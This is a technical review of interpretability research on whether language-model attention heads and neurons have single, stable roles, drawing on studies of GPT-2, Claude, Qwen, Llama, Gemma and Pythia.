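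To measure how much of the head this covers, McDougall and colleagues built a restricted version that could do little except suppress copies. At each position, it kept only what the head read from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. From that, it kept only the part that lowered the logit of the token it had read. They then compared how far the model's predictions moved under this restriction with how far they moved when the researchers mean-ablated the head's direct effect:

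$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{restricted}}}{D_{\text{ablated}}}$$

Here $D$ is the average KL divergence from the original predictions, which measures how different two probability distributions are. On text like GPT-2's training data, the result was 76.9%. Restricting only which tokens the head could read from gave 95.2%, and restricting only what it could write gave 81.1%, so most of what the description misses is in what the head writes. The experiment kept the head's real attention weights on the remaining tokens, so the 76.9% is not evidence that the description can predict when the head will act or how strongly. McDougall and colleagues say they have not explained this.

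On repeated sequences of random tokens, a task with no names in it, the same head does more than any other in GPT-2 small to suppress the token that an induction head would promote. McDougall and colleagues conclude that a component can seem to run an algorithm specific to one task when it is doing something more general.

The second HeadVis head appears to be another case of this. In 2025, Kamath and colleagues traced how Claude Haiku 3.5 picks "B" when asked whether the Second World War ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865. A small group of heads attended to the correct option because "correct answer" features were active there. They confirmed this by weakening those features on the correct option and adding them to a wrong one, which changed the model's answer. They also warned that they named heads for their role in the prompt being studied and did not expect a head to have only that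 role on other text.

(Other models may answer such questions differently. A forum post on the Llama 3 family, *“Correct Answer Features” Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities*, disputes that such features are the explanation there, although it allows that its method could miss a mechanism that works indirectly.)

Luger and colleagues examined the ordinary text on which one of these "answer-selection" heads was most active. None of the top examples was a multiple-choice question. The examples included dialogue between two speakers and sentiment classification. In each case the researchers examined, the head attended to content that the model had in some way marked as relevant, and copied it. They suggest that the head's real job is to help the model repeat something from earlier in the text by identifying what is about to recur.

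A third head, for "fuzzy" induction, has a similar division between a simple OV half and a more abstract QK half. In one poem, the head attended from "gleam" at the end of a line to the newline after "dream". There was no earlier "gleam", so a literal induction head would have had no match. QK attribution showed that a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line had matched a feature for a newline after an "ee" sound. The OV half then copied the newline, as in ordinary induction. Luger and colleagues also found induction heads that match a word with its translation, a word with its antonym, or the first item of one list with the first item of another.

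It seems reasonable to call this one job, because the head still finds what followed the last similar thing and copies it, only with a broader notion of similarity. But two heads that fit this description can do different work. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) found that in Llama-2-7b, ablating one set of heads damaged word-for-word copying, while ablating another damaged copying by meaning.

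### How many heads have several jobs?

The best-known estimate comes from *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024), which surveyed the attention heads in GPT-2 small and concluded that at least 90% are polysemantic.

They trained one sparse autoencoder for each layer, on the outputs of all 12 heads joined end to end. Each feature $d_i$ is then a long vector with one slice per head, and the relative length of a slice indicates how much of the feature comes from that head:

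$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

For each of the 144 heads, Krzyzanowski looked through the ten features with the highest $h_{i,k}$ and judged whether they were closely related. Only 14 heads had ten closely related features. The other 130, or 90%, counted as having at least two jobs.

Kissane and colleagues tested one of the 130 heads, head 2 in layer 10, without using the autoencoder. Its top features had suggested that it both copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and completes web addresses. They made a set of prompts for each task and ablated every head in the layer in turn. Ablating head 2 had the largest effect on both tasks. This supports the claim that the head has two jobs, though ablation alone can't rule out that both rely on a common operation.

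The 90% figure is probably too high, partly because a sparse autoencoder tends to split one general job into many features. It does this because each feature can write in only one direction. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of induction features, each for a different token, such as "'board' is next by induction". Someone who knows about induction will recognise these as a single job. But if such a survey included the answer-selection head, its ten features might concern quiz answers, film reviews and speakers in a dialogue. An annotator with no reason to suspect that these features do the same job would probably mark the head as polysemantic.

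The criterion is also strict, since one stray feature in ten disqualifies a head. In samples of 30 features per layer, between 60% and 97% of the autoencoders' features were interpretable, depending on the layer. If every head had a single job, and its top ten features were interpretable at these rates, independently of one another, all ten would be interpretable for only about 35 of the 144 heads. This suggests that flaws in the autoencoders could account for many of the 130, though it isn't an estimate of the survey's error, because the top features are not a random sample and Krzyzanowski may well have disregarded an odd one.

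Other parts of the method lower the count. Ten features may not reveal a head's less prominent jobs, and ranking by $h_{i,k}$ misses anything a head does jointly with others. But the ranking also ignores how often a feature is active, so a head that nearly always does one thing and very rarely does another can count as polysemantic. It's therefore safer to treat the survey as evidence that heads with one obvious job are a minority in GPT-2 small than as a measurement of how many heads have several.

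Kissane and colleagues also found a head that needed a more precise label but had no second job. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5. Head 5 does induction when a single token repeats, while head 1 mostly does it only when at least two tokens in a row match. The researchers took real text with longer matches and replaced the second-to-last matching token with a random one, leaving a one-token match. Head 1's average attention to the token that induction would predict fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5's was still 0.43.

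### When do many behaviours count as one job?

*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) found that some heads in several translation models serve different grammatical relations, languages and tasks. It calls these heads "general-purpose" and suggests that some component of the information they write is useful for all of these. If so, they have one broad job, but the results would also fit heads with several narrow jobs.

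If a head has one job, a good description of it should let researchers predict what the head will do on inputs that nobody has tried. Researchers have to discover each job separately if the head has several, and there is no obvious point at which to stop looking.

In Luger and colleagues' PCA, the vectors of the line-width head formed clusters, while those of the answer-selection head formed one continuous cloud. This is useful evidence, but neither result is decisive. If the earlier toy head, which copies the name that agrees with the pronoun, had many women's and men's names in its vocabulary, its queries, keys and outputs would all form two clusters, one for "she" and one for "he", even though one short description covers everything it does. A head with a hundred small jobs might also fill the space between clusters and produce a cloud. Luger and colleagues note that PCA can also pick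 up differences that don't affect the attention score, or miss differences that do. They use it to generate hypotheses rather than to test them.

They got further by looking at how the head's weights treat different features. $W_{QK}$ is the product of a query matrix and a key matrix $W_K$. Two features $f$ and $g$ may be nearly unrelated in the residual stream, with a cosine similarity near zero, and yet be close together after the key matrix has transformed them:

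$$\cos(f, g) \approx 0 \quad \text{but} \quad \cos(f W_K,\, g W_K) \gg 0$$

When two features are close together on a head's key side, a query that attracts the head to one will tend to attract it to the other, so the head treats them as similar even if the rest of the model does not. For the answer-selection head, the features closest to "correct answer" also marked content as relevant, but most had no connection with multiple choice. The query side showed the same pattern. For the line-width head, the features closest to a year feature were all about years.

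This comparison of "virtual weights" is stronger evidence than PCA because it doesn't depend on which examples the researchers collected. It can show whether the head would match the multiple-choice query feature with the sentiment key feature, which ordinary text can't show because the two are never active together in practice. But the comparison still depends on the dictionary of features, which had 10 million entries here. A head's key space has far fewer dimensions than that, so some unrelated features must be near each other by accident, and a person has to judge whether the neighbours have anything in common. Luger and colleagues did this for only a handful of features. Their best guess is that the answer-selection head has one job, but they are not fully convinced, partly because they have no description precise enough to test.

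Kamath and colleagues found similar evidence for a group of heads that seem to check whether two things fit together. Given "The color of a banana is yellow", certain heads attend from the colour to "banana". If the colour is red, a different group of heads does so. The same two groups also distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". The weights suggest that these seemingly unrelated tasks share a common operation. The eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ are mostly positive for the first group, which roughly means that these heads match like with like, and mostly negative for the second. This is a property of the whole matrix, so it doesn't depend on any choice of features. Kamath and colleagues say they don't yet know how many kinds of mismatch these heads can detect.

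A more direct test would be to split a head into several new ones, each with a single behaviour, and check that together they reproduce the original. Luger and colleagues propose this for the line-width head but have not done it. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* describes a way to find separate, interpretable parts of a head's query-key space, which might help. Even a successful split would not settle whether the original head did several unrelated jobs, because an ordinary copying head could also be split into one that copies names and one that copies numbers, and few people would say that it had two jobs.

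A description of a head's job probably needs to be short, precise and correct on a broad range of text. The fourth HeadVis head shows how hard it can be to meet all three requirements. It attends mostly between places, people and teams, and it seems to avoid pairs that belong together. It attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, rather than to Modrić, who did. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as being in one country, though one is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities.

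The head's weights are consistent with this "same-set suppression". In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities are slightly similar, with an average cosine similarity of +0.17. After the head's query and key matrices transform them, their average similarity is −0.47, while the average for a country and cities in other countries is about zero.

The rule was much less clear on real text. Some of the head's strongest examples had nothing to do with places, and in others all the places came from the same region. In one passage, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an apparently irrelevant "a". The passage was about Zambia, and an earlier head had written Zambian features at the position of the "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08, as the rule predicts. But the median for the other 51 African countries was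 only 0.27, so something about Ivory Coast or that sentence must also have mattered. Luger and colleagues think they have found only part of what this head does with places.

The copy-suppression head is the only head discussed here for which researchers have measured how much of the head's effect across ordinary text a general description explains. More such measurements should now be possible. Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* that the website Neuronpedia had made HeadVis displays available for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

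## Do individual neurons keep one meaning?

A neuron is simpler than an attention head because it only adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, at varying strength. Yet until recently, most interpretability researchers thought individual neurons had no stable meaning worth looking for.

The main reason for doubting that individual neurons keep one meaning was that they fire on unrelated inputs. The best-known example, from an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models looked even harder to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls two results from 2023. In a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about what it did. An automated project at OpenAI, which Cammarata had started, found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most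 generous measure.

Superposition seemed to explain this. If a network combines whichever features rarely interfere with each other, the mixture in each neuron is close to arbitrary. Shone and Dunlap (2026) mention two further worries in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*: models appeared to represent the same concept differently from layer to layer, and facts appeared to involve many neurons. Much of the field therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, hoping that each learned feature would have one meaning.

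In autumn 2026, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire, and Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic, argued that the field had given up on neurons too early.

### What counts as one job

In an essay Goodfire published in October, Cammarata disputes both the old evidence and the explanation. Much early research used an image model called InceptionV1, and almost no neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata trained a version of the same size on the same data, but with later improvements to the architecture, and 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. A shortage of neurons therefore can't have been the main problem. In smaller versions, a neuron covered a broader category, such as many kinds of car, rather than a mixture of unrelated things. This is good evidence about one image model, but language models have far more to represent.

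For language models, the essay relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. They count "poles" rather than neurons. Qwen3-32B has gated neurons, whose activation is the product of two factors:

$$n = \text{SiLU}(x \cdot w^{\text{gate}})\,(x \cdot w^{\text{up}})$$

The SiLU function stays near zero for strongly negative inputs and leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged. When the first factor is large, the gate is open and the activation takes the sign of the second factor. The neuron can then add its output vector or subtract it, and these are its two poles. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles do mainly one job, though many of these also respond to a few related things, or offshoots. Roughly 7% do two jobs that are related to each other, and researchers don't yet understand a further 2–4%. A neuron with a different job at each pole would count as two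 poles with one main job each, so the 90% is not the share of neurons that do only one thing.

The offshoots come from what Cammarata calls recursive generalization. One neuron first detected "iy", then during training came to also detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Somebody who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic. The history explains the combination, but it doesn't make the neuron safer to edit, because changing its output vector would affect both "iy" and "do it yourself". Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as a single thing, and cares more about why things share a neuron than about the count.

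The companion paper from November tries to make "job" more precise. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In this design, each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The researchers sorted a neuron's firings by the circuits they belong to instead of by the texts that caused them:

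1. For each firing, they traced which upstream neurons drove it and which downstream neurons used its output. The result is a subcircuit.
2. They worked out what each subcircuit computes.
3. They clustered the subcircuits. Each cluster is a "mode", a group of firings with similar causes and similar uses.

Suppose a neuron fires on both chess openings and battle plans. It has one mode if the same upstream neurons detect planning in both cases and the same downstream neurons use its output, but two modes if chess and battles involve different sets of neurons.

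Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounts for the overwhelming share of their causal effect. This definition of a mode suits questions about roles better than a judgement about whether two texts seem related, but it makes the result hard to compare with older ones, because a neuron can respond to a strange mixture of texts and still have one mode. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Even a neuron with a dominant mode can have others, such as the "Colorado" neuron in their paper, which has a rare "Tornado" mode.

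### How well a description predicts a neuron

If a neuron has a stable role, a short description should predict when the neuron fires. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on each neuron and write a description, then gave the description to another model and tested it in three ways.

The second model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test. The explanation "mentions of Colorado" would do well because few random passages mention Colorado. It would do well even if the neuron occasionally fired on something else, as long as most of the activating passages in the test mentioned Colorado.

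In the second test, the model used the description to simulate the neuron's activation token by token. Ablating the neuron damages the model's predictions, and putting in the simulated activations undid 73% of the damage that a perfect simulation could have undone. That figure applies only where the neuron fires strongly. This test is more demanding than the one for the copy-suppression head in GPT-2 small, which kept the head's real attention weights, because here the description also has to predict how strongly the neuron fires.

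Text written from the descriptions made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A description that makes this possible captures something that drives the neuron, but it could still miss other things that do.

### One output for unrelated contexts

Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron writes as well as what makes it fire. For example, neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on a prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel. It promotes the token "John" in both cases, although by the older standard it looks polysemantic because password cracking has nothing to do with the Gospels.

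This neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it subtracts its output vector. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the vector lowers the logit of "John" by 0.5 per unit of activation. An activation of −4 then contributes −4 × −0.5 = +2 to that logit, whether the prompt is about passwords or the Bible. An earlier automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John. Such descriptions are based on what the input texts have in common, and here the common element is the next word. Cammarata reports a similar mistake with a neuron for the *Titanic*, whose apparently unrelated firings often came just before the word "boat". The tool that labelled them had used only the preceding text.

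The John neuron has one role if we define the role by its output, which can be described in one word. Its firing conditions are harder to summarise, because a full account would have to list the contexts in which somebody or something called John is relevant. It might also have two modes in the Goodfire sense, if different upstream neurons recognise the program and the evangelist.

The weights fix a neuron's output vector, so the neuron writes the same thing in every context, apart from sign and strength. But the vector could itself be a mixture that promotes two unrelated words whenever the neuron fires. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is evidence against only that kind of mixing. It doesn't rule out neurons that fire for unrelated reasons, like the John neuron, or neurons that add one concept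 when their activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative.

Shone and Dunlap also tested the worry about layers by moving neurons' outputs from one layer to another. Every later layer reads what a neuron adds to the stream, so if layers used different codes, the same vector could mean one thing in the next layer and something else ten layers on. They found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. On the third worry, they found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent related concepts. In a companion piece on safety applications, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector", meaning a fixed push in one direction that the context switches on.

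There are also theoretical reasons to expect little superposition in neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks that models compress many features into the residual stream but not into the neurons. Compression is much more necessary in the stream. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, each layer has 14,336 neurons, whereas all 32 layers share a stream of 4,096 dimensions. Linsefors argues that if the neurons were in superposition as well, the features would interfere too much, and the burden of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit of the extra capacity. Linsefors also points out that a method for splitting MLP weights into parts found fewer active parts than neurons. Even without superposition, though, a neuron could still have several roles.

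### Which firings count

The Goodfire paper describes neurons by their activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, which leaves out about 94% of each neuron's activations. Tigges and colleagues defend this choice by showing that weak activations matter little overall. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of expert activations on each forward pass raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so the same change looks larger in perplexity, the measure used for frozen attention heads. If a model's loss is 2, a rise of 2.9% is 0.058, and perplexity goes up by about 6%. That is still modest for removing so much. But the figure is an average, and weak firings could matter a great deal on some text even if they are unimportant on most. Weak firings also seem less tidy. Cammarata says that including more of them tends to add related things to the list of what a neuron responds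 to, as when a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him. Rewriting a neuron's output vector also changes its effect when it fires weakly.

The 2.9% result comes from a single model, so inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token, but a larger number of them. The same post questions whether neurons inside experts are as selective as they look. A neuron in an expert only receives the tokens that the router sends there, so it can look specialised even if the router has done most of the sorting. In two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens they were sent, and they looked almost as selective when a simple clustering of the same tokens replaced the router. The researchers haven't run this check on the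 model that Goodfire used, and they note that the router in that model depends much less on what the token is, so the explanation may not apply there.

### Which texts count

The router is a special case of the broader objection that a neuron's apparent meaning depends on the texts one looks at. On a corpus of theology, the John neuron might seem to be about the Gospels. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that the choice of prompts is crucial to Goodfire's conclusions, because the point of interpretability is to anticipate what a model will do in situations nobody has examined. The post suggests trying the descriptions on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, gibberish, "glitch" tokens that make models behave oddly, system prompts, and jailbreaks. It also proposes that an explanation should tell us more about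 what the model will do than reading the prompt would.

Neither the post nor Goodfire's 95% shows whether the descriptions work on text such as jailbreaks and glitch tokens. The post has no results of its own, and Goodfire's figure comes from random passages of an ordinary corpus, which would contain few examples of either.

Some neurons seem to respond to unrelated kinds of content, even in ordinary text. *DUNE* (2026), which presents a method for splitting neurons into more specific subunits, shows three mixed neurons from one layer of Gemma 3 270M, a very small Google model. One responds to web styling code and conversational prose, another to passages about chemistry, biology and software, and the third to mathematical notation and everyday prose. The third neuron's automated description scored 0.93, so a high score does not guarantee that a neuron responds to only one kind of text. These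 examples count against the idea that every neuron has one meaning on the input side. They are weaker evidence against Goodfire's view, because they group firings by text without tracing what caused each firing or how the model used it. A small model may also have more mixed neurons than a large one.

### Readable neurons and complex behaviour

Before the Goodfire essay, Arora, Wu and colleagues (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, 2026) looked for the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B choose "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". Earlier comparisons had favoured learned features over neurons, partly because they used the coordinates of an MLP's output instead of the activations of its neurons. Switching to activations made the circuits about a hundred times smaller. When the researchers also used a better method to score each neuron's influence, roughly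 200 neurons reproduced the model's preference almost perfectly, about as few units as learned features required. They also found small sets of neurons for the steps in answering a question that goes from a city to its state and then to the state's capital.

These results make neurons a practical unit for tracing circuits, but a neuron that is useful in a verb-agreement circuit can do something else in other contexts. Verb agreement and a two-step lookup are also simpler than most of what people want to understand about language models.

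*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) searched ten million prompts of ordinary text for groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that are repeatedly influential together, then tested each group on new prompts. A group counted as explaining a layer's contribution to a prediction if removing the group changed the prediction substantially, but removing nearly all the other neurons in that layer did not. Groups of up to 128 neurons explained at least one layer on 10.3% of prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. They explained at least twelve layers on 3.3% of prompts.

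The groups that pass do so on new prompts, which is better evidence of a stable role than a list of texts that activate a neuron. But for about nine prompts in ten, no layer has such an explanation. Shilov and colleagues caution that their method may miss groups, that its results are sensitive to the data, and that each run puts a neuron in only one group even though it may take part in several mechanisms.

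Cammarata's essay has a more striking example of neurons acting as a group. Qwen3-32B correctly answers "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*, but answers "Simba" after 18 neurons associated with the film are removed. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested what such a demonstration can establish, using three smaller models and 12 neurons for each question. When the question was who killed the father of the film's main character, copying in the neurons' activations from a simpler question about who the main character is moved the answer towards "Simba". Across all the questions, each group of neurons had a similar pattern of effects when its question was rephrased, but little effect on different questions. The median effect on a group's own question was 1.5 to 1.9 times the model's original preference for the right answer, compared with 0.1 to 0.2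 times on other questions.

So these neurons were fairly specific to their subject and stable across wordings, as Goodfire's account would predict. But different neurons could have the same effect. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone.

In a separate experiment on capital cities, Yavuz found that setting the activations of 12 neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%. Replacing their activations with those from questions about other capitals had almost no effect, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The model relied on these neurons, but the experiment showed no sign that they carried information about any particular city.

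### The same output can have different effects

A neuron that always writes the same vector can still affect the answer in different ways, because the effect depends on what the rest of the model does with that vector. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a language model toward four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer toward one task but, when added together, steer toward an unrelated third. These vectors were trained to have these effects, so they don't show how often a model's own neurons behave this way. But a neuron also adds one vector at many strengths, alongside the vectors of thousands of other neurons, so its effect could vary in similar ways.

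In one group that Shilov and colleagues found, a neuron's effect depends heavily on which of the others are active. The group's six neurons, each in a different layer, promote words that begin with a vowel after "an". The researchers switched off nearly all the other neurons in those layers and tried every combination of the six. With none of them on, the KL divergence from the model's normal predictions averaged 4.56. Turning on only the layer 14 neuron reduced it to 0.68. With all six on, it was 0.06, and switching off any one of them, including the layer 14 neuron, hardly changed it. A researcher who ablated the six one at a time would see little effect each time and could wrongly infer that the model needs none of them.

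## Why can the same head help one answer and hurt another?

Like the layer 14 neuron in the vowel group, an attention head can have a large effect on the answer in one situation and a small effect in another. The effect can also change sign. The head's weights are the same each time, so the difference has to come from the task, something else in the prompt, or the other components.

### When the task changes

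Language models can often work out a task from a few examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Researchers can combine the outputs of certain heads into a "function vector", which makes a model do the task without examples in the prompt. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, found that many heads that respond to the examples hinder the task.

Wang gave three Pythia models, the smallest with 410 million parameters, prompts such as "3,5,A 1,2,B 4,5,A 2,3,B 6,3,". The hidden rule here labels a pair A if its sum is above 7, so the right answer is A. One family of tasks used rules like this, which compare the numbers with a threshold or with each other. In the other family, the label depended on whether the sum was divisible by a particular number.

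Wang shortlisted heads whose direct contribution to the answer depended on the labels in the examples, along with those whose contribution was largest overall. To find out whether each head helped, Wang compared prompts that ended in the same pair of numbers but had examples of different rules, and intervened only on one head's direct contribution to the answer. If $R$ is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, the head's score is the average over pairs of prompts of

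$$\frac{R_{\text{direct}} - R_{\text{corrupted}}}{R_{\text{clean}} - R_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

The clean prompt has the original rule, the corrupted prompt has the other rule, and "direct" is the run with the intervention. A score of 0.1 means the head's contribution moves the model a tenth of the way back to its answer on the clean prompt, and a negative score means it moves the model further away. Heads with significant scores are called "writers" if they score at least 0.05 and "cancellers" if they score −0.05 or less. Across the six combinations of model and task family, Wang counted 54 writers and 27 cancellers, though some heads appear in both families.

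On 500 new prompts for each of the six combinations, zero-ablating the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points, so the cancellers' effect is stable across prompts for the same task. But before ablation, the models chose the right one of two labels only 55–61% of the time. Mean ablation also gave less consistent results, changing accuracy by −0.2 to +7.4 points.

Mean-ablating the *writers* also raised accuracy by 4 to 9 points on the divisibility tasks, even though it lowered the average $R$. Accuracy depends only on which label scores higher, so small changes on many prompts can correct the answers while large changes on a few prompts lower the average. Whether a head helps can therefore depend on the metric.

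In the 410M model, the two groups almost cancelled out on the threshold tasks:

| Heads removed | Change in $R$, zero ablation | Change in $R$, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 writers | −0.25 | −0.34 |
| 6 cancellers | +0.29 | +0.29 |
| All 14 | 0.00 | −0.17 |

Zero-ablating all 14 heads together therefore hides both groups' effects. Mean ablation gives a different result, so the near-perfect balance is partly an artifact of zero ablation.

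Wang then tested the same heads on other tasks. The six cancellers still opposed the right answer when the model had to name a country's capital. But when it had to give a word's antonym, ablating them lowered the right answer's logit by 1.56, so they supported the right answer there. The three cancellers from the divisibility tasks had no clear effect on antonyms. All three are among the six, so the large effect must involve at least one of the other three heads.

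This reversal is good evidence that "canceller" describes a head's effect on a particular task, not a fixed role. The comparison is imperfect because Wang measured only the right answer's logit on the antonym task, without comparing it to a wrong answer's logit. Anything that lowered all the logits equally would also look like a loss of support.

Wang found that nearly all of the negative contribution from head 4 in layer 11, one of the cancellers in both task families, came from what it read at the labels in the examples. Shuffling the vectors it read, while keeping its attention weights fixed, removed 82% of that contribution on the threshold tasks and 52% on the divisibility tasks. So the head does more than push against one label regardless of the prompt. Nobody has found a short description of what it computes. But the copy-suppression head in GPT-2 small shows how a function that is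 useful in general can work against the right answer on a particular task.

### When something else in the prompt changes

A head can promote different answers to the same question when another part of the prompt changes. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers wrote 129 two-option multiple-choice questions and paired each with a statement that the user intended to do harm with the answer. The model got every question right without the statement, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the statement was included, about the rate expected from guessing.

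The researchers first checked whether the statement had changed which answer the model represented as correct. In 93% of cases, the "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option than on the wrong one. They then checked which option the answer-selection heads attended to. These heads often attended to the wrong option, so the change must happen at or before the attention step rather than in a later component.

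QK attribution, which splits an attention score into contributions from pairs of features, suggested why. The usual pairing of a "correct answer" feature with a feature for needing a multiple-choice answer still raised the right option's score. But a "refuse-and-redirect" feature, which is active when the model detects a harmful request and offers an alternative, was now active on the query side. Its pairing with "harm detection" features on the key side lowered that score.

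As an invented example, suppose the usual match adds 3 to the right option's score and nothing to the wrong option's. If the right option looks more harmful, the second interaction might subtract 4 from its score and only 0.5 from the wrong option's. The totals are then −1 and −0.5, so the head attends more to the wrong option. The same fixed QK circuit can therefore favour either option.

Steering against the refuse-and-redirect feature restored accuracy to 93%. Changing only the queries of some heads in the middle layers gave the same result, which is fairly strong evidence that the effect works through attention. The evidence about harm-detection features is less clear. Weakening one such feature on the right option did not reliably restore accuracy, but strengthening it on the wrong option brought accuracy to 81%. Anthropic presents all of this as preliminary. The harmful statements did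 not affect the base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant.

"Attends to the correct answer" is a poor description of these heads under harmful intent. Luger and colleagues suggested a broader description, that such a head finds what the model is about to repeat, which might still hold. If the model is going to give the wrong answer, a head that attends to that answer could be performing its usual function.

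### Memory against the prompt

A prompt can also contradict something the model learned in training. Earlier research divided the heads involved into "memory heads", which promote the answer the model remembers, and "context heads", which promote the answer in the prompt. Li, Chen and Tong (2025) argue in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* that many important heads do both.

Gemma, a small Google model, was asked for the capitals of countries after being given a false answer. The simpler prompts stated the false answer in one sentence, while the harder ones supported it with a paragraph of made-up evidence. The table shows how the probability of the false answer changed when heads were removed one at a time. It covers the four heads whose removal raised that probability most with the simpler prompts.

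| Head removed | One false sentence | A false paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

All four heads suppressed the false answer when the prompt contained one false sentence, but two of them promoted it when the prompt contained a paragraph instead. The country and the question were the same in both versions, so labels based on the one-sentence prompts would have been wrong for half of these heads on the paragraph prompts.

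The same paper shows how one head can serve both purposes, using a model with two layers and one head in each. The first head records which token came before each position, as in induction. The second attends both to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word, with score $C_1$, and to the subject of a fact, with score $C_2$. When it attends to the first, it copies the token with strength $C_3$. When it attends to the second, it writes the remembered answer with strength $C_4$. Because the softmax exponentiates scores, the remembered answer wins if

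$$e^{C_2} C_4 > e^{C_1} C_3$$

If $C_1 = 2$ and the other three numbers are 1, the two sides are 2.7 and 7.4, so the model repeats the prompt's answer. If the first head is removed, the second no longer has information about which token followed the earlier occurrence. That token's score drops from 2 to 0 and the right-hand side falls to 1, so the model gives the remembered answer instead. Both heads had seemed to promote the prompt's answer, but the second recalls facts once the first is removed. Removing both heads would therefore lose the remembered answer as well.

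Something similar may happen in Gemma. When the false paragraph was in the prompt, the average probability of the true capital was 0.03. Removing the head whose removal helped most raised it to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24. Removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14, although removing each of the ten alone had helped.

To get around this, the researchers recorded the chosen heads' outputs in a normal run of the model, then added scaled copies of those outputs in a second run. The correction therefore did not depend on how each head reacted to changes in the others. Across six kinds of facts with false paragraphs, this raised Gemma's average accuracy from 0.2% to 73.4%, compared with 52.7% for a version that ran the model once.

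### Roles that depend on which other heads are active

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, developed a way to test all of a model's heads together. They multiply each head's output by a gate between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on), keep the model's own weights fixed, and adjust the gates to make the model predict the right text on a given task. The quantity they minimise is

$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x; G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{\ell,h} \sigma^{-1}(G_{\ell,h})$$

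The first term is the ordinary loss for text $y$ after prompt $x$. The second term applies a small push to every gate, where $\sigma^{-1}$ is a function that increases with the gate. Without this push, a gate near 1 could mean either that the head is needed or just that nothing had moved the gate.

They fit the gates twice from the same starting point. A positive $\lambda$ pushes gates towards 1 and produces a matrix called $G^+$, while a negative $\lambda$ pushes them towards 0 and produces $G^-$. A head's role depends on whether its gate resists the push:

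| Role | Gate in $G^+$ | Gate in $G^-$ | Expected effect of ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | Performance falls |
| Interfering | Low | Low | Performance rises |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | Little change |

When Nam and colleagues ablated heads in four Llama 3 models, performance changed in the expected directions. But the heads' roles often changed when they repeated the fitting with a different random seed and the same model, task and data. On a set of syntax tasks, 68–73% of heads were facilitating for at least one of ten seeds, but at most 1.5% were facilitating for all ten. Roles were more consistent in mathematics, where 18–38% of heads were facilitating for all ten seeds.

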